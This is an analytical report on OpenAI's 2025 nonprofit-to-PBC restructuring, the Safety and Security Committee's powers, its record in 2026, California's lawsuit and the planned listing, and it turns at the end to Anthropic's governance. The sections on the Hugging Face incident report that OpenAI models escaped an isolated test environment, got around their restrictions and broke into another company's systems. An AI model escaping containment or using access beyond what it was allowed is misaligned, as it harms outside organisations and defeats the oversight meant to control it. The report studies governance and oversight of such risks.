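Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan leaked, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes at this level (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated separately for about a year and a half.

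The two attorneys general could influence OpenAI without winning a case. Billions of dollars of investment depended on the restructuring, and a lawsuit could have delayed it for months or years. OpenAI therefore had a strong incentive to negotiate, even if its lawyers expected to win.

### The reversal in May 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a takeover. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defense against a bid by Musk. Besides protecting the public from Altman's team, nonprofit control could help that team block an unwanted buyer.

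"Control" could also mean very little. A nonprofit that appoints a PBC's directors has some influence over them, but those directors normally have to balance the mission against profit. The old company's operating agreement put the mission first. Not For Private Gain pointed out this difference in a second letter that month and asked for the new company's charter to do the same.

The attorneys general pressed OpenAI harder over the summer, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and violent delusions. In September they wrote to the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce that requirement.

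OpenAI also had some leverage. According to Obsolete, which cites The Wall Street Journal, its executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The final agreement nevertheless begins with a promise to keep both headquarters in California, and its preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. As an elected official, Bonta has reasons unrelated to safety to want OpenAI to stay.

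### Appointing directors and vetoing changes

OpenAI and California signed a memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. The next day, Delaware said in a statement that it did not object, subject to largely the same conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) published the memorandum, which has 28 numbered paragraphs.

The Foundation's power over the board comes from Class N stock, which only it owns. As long as it holds this stock, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections. The Foundation also owns ordinary stock, which made up 26% of the company in October 2025, but it could sell all of that and still choose the board. If it instead gave up its Class N stock, it would be an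 ordinary minority shareholder with a 26% stake. The memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to do so.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the mission in its charter or its corporate governance guidelines;
- agree to a merger or similar deal that counts as a liquidation, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors;
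- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

These vetoes mostly stop the PBC from weakening the Foundation's control. They do not let the Foundation run the business, set its budget or dismiss the chief executive directly. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive and the PBC's directors refused, it would first have to replace enough of those directors. The old nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive by its own vote, as it did in 2023.

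The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt these principles, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the PBC's certificate of incorporation doesn't include the promise. Including it there would have made it legally binding.

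### The mission-only rule

On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits or anyone else's interests. This is the biggest departure from an ordinary PBC.

Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost $5 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that the delay was good for the company in the long run. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the danger to the public, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the lost revenue. Under the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's PBC, directors who follow this rule do not breach their duties or face any liability, so an investor who lost money because of the delay would have almost no case.

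The rule doesn't specify what the mission requires. A director could sincerely believe that an early release benefits humanity because the model will speed up medical research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Both arguments concern the mission, though they also favor the profitable choice.

Enforcement is also uneven. Shareholders can sue a PBC's board, but they would rarely sue it for being too careless in pursuit of their profits. Enforcement in those cases would fall to the attorneys general, who would first have to find out how the directors reached their decision.

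### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation, not the PBC. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require the PBC to reduce a model's risks or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release. This matters because a committee that could act only when a model failed a test would depend on the people who designed the test.

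The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The first chair under the new structure is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter can attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives everything the PBC's directors receive, including any extra material on safety. One of the 2023 directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so guaranteed access to information is an improvement.

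The Foundation can also use the PBC's staff, research and models free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle ask OpenAI's researchers to run further tests on a model before voting.

Still, the memorandum leaves the Foundation's board a lot of room to weaken the committee. Only the committee's chair has to stay off the PBC's board, so every other member could sit on it. The Foundation must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but there is no minimum notice period and the state's consent isn't required. Part-time directors may also struggle to supervise thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, which the memorandum doesn't require. According to Not For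 Private Gain (2026), the committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

### Separate directors and notice to the state

The Foundation had one year from the restructuring to have a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the PBC's board. Two directors can raise objections and keep each other informed, but they can't outvote the other six. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board itself decides who meets this standard.

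Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on how their duties on each board differ. The PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The Foundation has to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's control or mission, a reduction in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice period doesn't start until the state has all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

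The 21-day rule gives the attorney general three weeks to negotiate or go to court over a proposed change, but no power to veto it. That is far better than learning about the change afterward, when a judge might be reluctant to undo it.

Senior PBC managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must also report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. In return, California agreed not to object to the restructuring, as long as the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

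### How shareholders can dismiss a director

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but shareholders as well as the Foundation can remove them. The PBC's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's ordinary shares count in this vote. If the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the shares and votes against a removal, and everyone votes, the part of all other votes needed to succeed is

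(2/3) / (1 − *f*).

If the Foundation casts 260 of 1,000 votes against removing a director, the investors who want the director gone need 667 of the remaining 740, or about 90%.

The threshold falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at an $852 billion valuation, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. If that valuation included the new money and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, a 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22.3%. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if the Foundation later sold most or all of its stock.

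| Foundation's stake | Part of other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 22.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

Fried and Reiter cite the same provision but read it differently. In their account, the Foundation's shares don't count, so two thirds of the other shares are enough. On that reading, if the Foundation holds 26%, investors would need 67% of the other votes instead of 90%.

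On either reading, Microsoft could have blocked a removal in October 2025. It was the PBC's largest shareholder, with about 27%, and the shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation owned 47%. That 47% is less than two thirds of all the shares, and also less than two thirds of the 74% that the Foundation didn't own. Investors who wanted to remove a director for being too cautious would therefore have needed Microsoft's support.

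Even a successful vote would not give investors control, because on a board of seven they could remove only two directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could still use the power against directors who put the mission first. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite," and these limits mostly support their view. But the threat could matter to a director who fears a public vote of no confidence from nearly every investor.

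### Do the same people sit on both boards?

At the time of the deal, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

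Fried and Reiter quote OpenAI as saying that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and the business moving together. Separate boards can withhold information from each other or fight, and the 2023 crisis showed how badly a divided company can go wrong. But if the two boards always agree, it makes little difference that one of them governs a charity.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave a better defense. He argued that the directors owe a legal duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, whatever else they do, and that the attorneys general can enforce that duty. If he is right, the new structure depends less on the directors' independence than on how closely the two attorneys general watch them.

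The independence of three directors is also open to question. According to Obsolete, watchdog groups have documented that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo run businesses that are OpenAI's customers or could profit from its growth. The PBC's board still counts all three as independent.

### What counts as safety?

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues," which the PBC's charter doesn't define. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, warned that OpenAI could classify most decisions about pricing, partnerships, computing power and release dates as ordinary business. thezvi quotes this warning in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

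The memorandum partly answers it, because the rule covers every action and decision of the SSC. When the committee takes up a question, it must decide based on the mission alone. But it has to take up the question first, and the rule probably doesn't cover subjects such as OpenAI's lobbying against AI regulation, which could affect public safety as much as the release of a single model.

Investors have the opposite fear. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, tell prospective shareholders that the Foundation has sole authority over an undefined category of decisions. Both are members of EyesOnOpenAI, so they have a reason to make the structure sound alarming to investors. But nearly every decision about a powerful model bears on safety, and a determined committee could use the vague wording to claim a lot of power.

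Outsiders can't settle the question by reading the relevant documents. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and the contract behind its approval right is also private. California can check the contract because it is entitled to a copy, but researchers, journalists and the public the charity exists to benefit cannot see it.

### The price of the deal

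The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. In exchange, it received the 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution. The mission-only rule forbids the SSC from considering money, but it may not stop this incentive from influencing directors. The Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director could easily come to believe that a higher share price is good for humanity. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't tell how strong the incentive is. OpenAI presents this financial link as an advantage, because the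 Foundation will have more to spend if the company does well.

Critics also dispute whether the exchange was fair. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates on his blog, thezvi, that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, mainly because the profit caps would have sent it most of the profits if OpenAI became enormously successful. Altman argued that the caps made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

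Aguilar and Bracy complain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. Delaware did have Moelis analyze the deal, but the state's announcement gives no valuation. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the public's money the attorneys general gave up for better safety rules. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks those rules could matter more than the money if they last, and calls them better than expected.

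### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, think the real danger is that the Foundation's directors will do too much. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for directors like these, who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. The only earlier example they know of is at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

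When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the brand its own board. Independent directors controlled that board, picked their own successors, and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021 the independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months, although its unpopular attempt to buy a consumer health business accounted for part of that. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently. The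 directors had hurt investors and also brought about the outcome they wanted to prevent, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the 2023 dismissal put investors' money at risk and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left, some to found competitors. They conclude that it could happen again because the Foundation's directors still answer only to themselves and the state.

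The comparison is useful but rests on two cases. The directors at Ben & Jerry's worked alongside Unilever for two decades before the arrangement broke down, and a safety committee that prevented one disaster in its first 20 years would probably have been worth the trouble. The 2023 dispute was also mainly about whether the board could trust Altman, a problem an ordinary board might face too. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried has been an expert witness in a private arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

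Later events at Ben & Jerry's may be more relevant to OpenAI. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner rewrote the brand's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified the board's chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. The California memorandum guards against this tactic. The PBC can't change its bylaws to the particular disadvantage of Class N stock without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to notify the state first if the change materially reduced its rights.

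Fried expects the pressure to come from a public offering. The current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy," he told Gioino, but the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price. California would have to agree in writing, so its attorney general would face much the same choice as in 2025, with OpenAI's investors waiting for an answer and the company's jobs still in the state.

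## OpenAI in 2026: how the nonprofit has used its power

The 2025 terms allow the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said the committee had delayed several models by May 2026. Two months later OpenAI disclosed its most serious known safety failure, which mainly involved a model it had never planned to release.

### The delays the committee asked for

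Kolter described the committee's work under oath on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which cites the trial transcript.

This is better evidence of board-level safety oversight than anything public about Meta or Alphabet. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay that let a competitor get ahead.

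The committee's authority dates from a board resolution of September 2024, so one or both formal requests may have come before the agreement with the attorneys general. The testimony may therefore show only that the committee was already working this way before the agreement, although Not For Private Gain counts it as proof that OpenAI is complying with the 2025 terms.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may accept the SSC's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they had little reason to oppose. There is no public example of the committee insisting on a delay that managers strongly opposed. In 2023 the nonprofit's board made a decision that most of the staff opposed and had to reverse it within five days.

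### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, so a committee that only reviewed models shortly before release would have had no chance to stop it. The SSC also oversees model development and can require safeguards, so it had the authority to intervene, but someone first had to tell it about the problem.

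OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed models getting around their restrictions in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the team's finding was, and the tests soon resumed. On June 27, responders had already linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required," as Not For Private Gain notes.

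If the warning did not reach the people running the response, it probably did not reach the SSC, a committee of part-time directors, either. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures. OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, doesn't address the question.

Knowing whether the committee was told about the problem would help show what needs fixing. If it wasn't, Kolter's right to see everything the company's directors receive is not enough, because it only helps when managers tell the directors about the problem. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger despite having the information it needed.

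OpenAI and California disagree about how the company learned of the unusual activity. OpenAI (2026) said its own security team discovered it. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after hearing from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later timeline, an internal alert led to an investigation on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

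### What the committee and the company did afterward

In July OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its review of the incident and was getting regular briefings on new restrictions. This meant the committee was supervising an inquiry that might need to examine the committee's own work. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation in August, which covered how the models had behaved but not what the directors had known.

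OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it thought Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. In a newsletter, OpenAI described this as slowing down so that work on safeguards could catch up. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The restrictions and delays held back OpenAI's work, but the company has not made clear whether the SSC required any of them or managers decided on their own.

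OpenAI published far more about the incident than companies usually do about a security failure, including a long technical report, but some members of Congress wanted more. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had removed important details from the report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, in a letter released by his office, called the company's answers insufficient because it had not handed over the logs. OpenAI also gave no account of the board's role, but neither complaint was about that.

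### A committee without its own staff

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by early September it still had no chief executive. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, for example, leads the Foundation's grants for making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full time on supervising the company.

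Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." The question was about researchers, so his answer should not be read as a full account of the Foundation's role, but it did leave out the Foundation's most important power.

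The committee can borrow the company's employees at no charge, but they report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews. Whether it gets candid information therefore depends on whether employees feel free to speak. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is their side of a dispute with a former employer, but the committee has good reason to find out whether they are right, because it has no staff of its own.

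Outside assessors could partly fill the gap. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings would be most useful to the SSC if it received them directly rather than through management.

### Three new directors

On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, it added David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

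On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board. He also sits on the SSC. Because he is only an observer on the company's board, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves the Foundation alone, ahead of the deadline in late October.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that faster AI progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify.

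The new appointments changed the voting arithmetic less than they might seem to. The last column shows how many of the directors who sit on both boards the Foundation-only directors would have to persuade to win a vote, assuming that the Foundation-only directors agree with each other, every Foundation director votes, and a simple majority decides.

| Foundation's board | Directors | On the Foundation's board only | On both boards | Extra votes needed |
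|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| After July 21, 2026 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| After September 9, 2026 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Christiano's appointment reversed the effect of the two July appointments. Kolter and Christiano together need four allies to replace a director of the company, the same number Kolter needed on his own a year earlier, but they now have nine possible allies instead of seven. Christiano's technical knowledge probably matters more than the extra vote, especially on a committee that has to judge whether a model is safe.

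The larger company board also makes it harder to dismiss Sam Altman. Doing so requires two thirds of its non-employee directors, which was four out of six before July 2026 and is now six out of eight.

Six of the ten directors serving in early September also had business ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the 2025 deal published on the deal's first anniversary, says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the deal. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman testified that he had stayed out of key discussions with companies in which he had invested, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. Such conflicts mainly endanger investors, but a director whose company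 depends on OpenAI's next model may also be reluctant to delay it.

### How critics rate the first year

In September Not For Private Gain went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and gave each a status.

| Status | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N stock still gives the Foundation control of the company's board |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC still has its approval right by contract |
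| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Three board committees made up only of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; a yearly public report |

The largest group of commitments is those that critics had to presume OpenAI was keeping, because the contracts, meetings and training sessions are private. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two undecided commitments.

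The suggestion that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule is the weakest part of the assessment. Not For Private Gain bases it largely on the Hugging Face incident, but directors can make a terrible safety decision without considering profit. Proving a breach would require records of what they considered.

Not For Private Gain's criticism of OpenAI's written safety rules is stronger. The Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe, dates from April 2025, and OpenAI missed its own target of reviewing it every year. The framework doesn't mention the SSC's power to stop a release. It also has no safeguards for models with the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level, but it put Astra in that category for hacking before updating the framework. In August OpenAI said it would make the update, and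 Not For Private Gain gives it some credit for that and for pausing work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of it. But the new framework mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. The legally enforceable rules are therefore poorly suited to the Hugging Face incident.

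The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It calls Christiano's appointment a last-minute step, which is unfair because the appointment was made about six weeks early. It says at one point that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its more detailed account spreads the closures over about two years, so some came before the restructuring. It also criticizes OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, but Not For Private Gain compared the legal mission with the 2025 terms and found no change.

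OpenAI has answered some of these charges. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company disputed an earlier claim, mentioned by Not For Private Gain, that it broke SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. On the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what went wrong, and that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. Not For Private Gain agrees that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

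The yearly report on progress toward the mission could settle some of these arguments. OpenAI had not published the first one by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover when the SSC has delayed models, what staff and money it has, and who told it about safety incidents. But the 2025 terms require only a public report showing progress, so OpenAI could publish one that barely mentions the SSC.

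### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the company and the Foundation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to properly oversee tests of models it knew to be dangerous. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its models more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstruction, saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these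 claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out, and that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no connection to a charity, so Bonta could presumably have sued over much of this conduct without the 2025 agreement. The agreement gives Bonta's office regular meetings with senior managers and Foundation directors, but if the allegations of obstruction are true, the state has not got the facts it wants from those meetings.

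Any penalty from suing the Foundation would come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. An injunction forcing OpenAI to secure its tests would avoid that problem and do more for the public.

The complaint also contains a warning about loss of control that uses the same words as Christiano's statement on joining the board, though the state attributes the warning to current and former OpenAI employees. The Foundation is now a defendant in a case that relies partly on a danger one of its directors has described.

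California has more than one inquiry into OpenAI. In July, two months before the Hugging Face investigation began, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had responded to a public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation of the company. Stan (2026) reports in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that a group of 42 state attorneys general is separately examining OpenAI's record on user safety, data and child protection.

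### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. It had set no date as of early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company is expected to list in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

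A listing alone would leave the Foundation's control through its Class N stock intact. But companies usually rewrite their charters when they go public, and that would be a convenient time to weaken the Foundation's control, if the Foundation agreed and gave California notice.

The SSC's approval right is easier to weaken because it comes from a private contract between the Foundation and the company, whose boards share nine directors. The two could narrow it without a shareholder vote, although the Foundation would have to notify California first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's rights will survive the listing.

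Class N stock would also probably make OpenAI a controlled company. The 2025 terms already require a majority of independent directors and three fully independent committees, so the exemption from exchange rules should matter less than it does at SpaceX.

A listing would give new shareholders some influence by lowering the stake they need to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. A safety-minded fund could afford that, but so could investors who think the company is too cautious. Neither would find it easy to win under Delaware law.

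Shareholders can also now remove three directors in a year instead of two, since the company's board grew from seven to nine members in July.

### What investors would learn

OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential for now. Before it markets its shares, the company will have to publish a version that describes the main risks, and investors can sue if that version is misleading. Federal rules also generally require a company to file any important contracts it has with its largest shareholders, so the listing might give the public its first look at the contract behind the SSC's approval right. The agreement with California did not make that contract public. Even if OpenAI files it, the company may be able to redact parts of it.

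The SEC reviews the prospectus, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes Aguilar and Bracy, has asked it to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks and what they could cost investors. The coalition says OpenAI would be the first charity-controlled company to go public. It also objects to an SEC plan to require less disclosure from companies that list at high valuations. In May, ten state attorneys general separately asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's documents.

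The coalition had also asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement before any listing and to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects its assets from conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project, which has a branch in the coalition. That request fits the coalition's concerns better than the letter to the SEC, because the SEC's job is to protect investors. It can make OpenAI explain that a committee might halt a profitable model, but it has no mandate to strengthen the committee.

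Clear disclosure could help the committee, because investors who are told before they buy shares that their profits won't count in safety decisions have little ground to complain about those decisions later. But the same warning could lower the price they are willing to pay.

OpenAI already needs the money. Its annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). NTV, citing Bloomberg, reports that Brockman told staff in early December that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, because a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business figures. The next delay the SSC asks for will probably cost the company more than the earlier ones did.

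## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Shareholders in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, elect three of its seven directors, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those shares were roughly 7% of the total, and their buyers can't outvote the Trust or the founders.

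### What the Trust is for

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it would not develop AI safely, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. They set up Anthropic as a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of a PBC may put its purpose ahead of profit, but shareholders normally choose the directors and can pick people who won't.

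Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to deal with that problem. The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they should lose no money if it delays a profitable model. They can therefore be paid for their time, but not in stock.

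Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped choose the first trustees. One of those trustees, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release.

The Trust also advises Anthropic's board and managers, but it does not run the company or set its strategy.

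### How the Trust won and lost its majority

Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The board later grew to seven seats, so a majority is now four.

| Date | Change on the board | Trust's directors | Other directors |
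|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, joins | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that directors elected by the Trust made up a majority of the board. Kreps stepped down on May 22. His seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board as it stood before the listing.

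The table follows loops in counting Liddell as one of the Trust's directors. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not say who had chosen him, and loops worked it out by elimination. Kingston, a business ethics professor who read the same announcements, thought at one point that Anthropic was probably counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the Trust's fourth director. The announcements left both readers unsure which directors the Trust, supposedly the public's representative, had picked.

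### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for the listing. The descriptions below come from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
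| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders control (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
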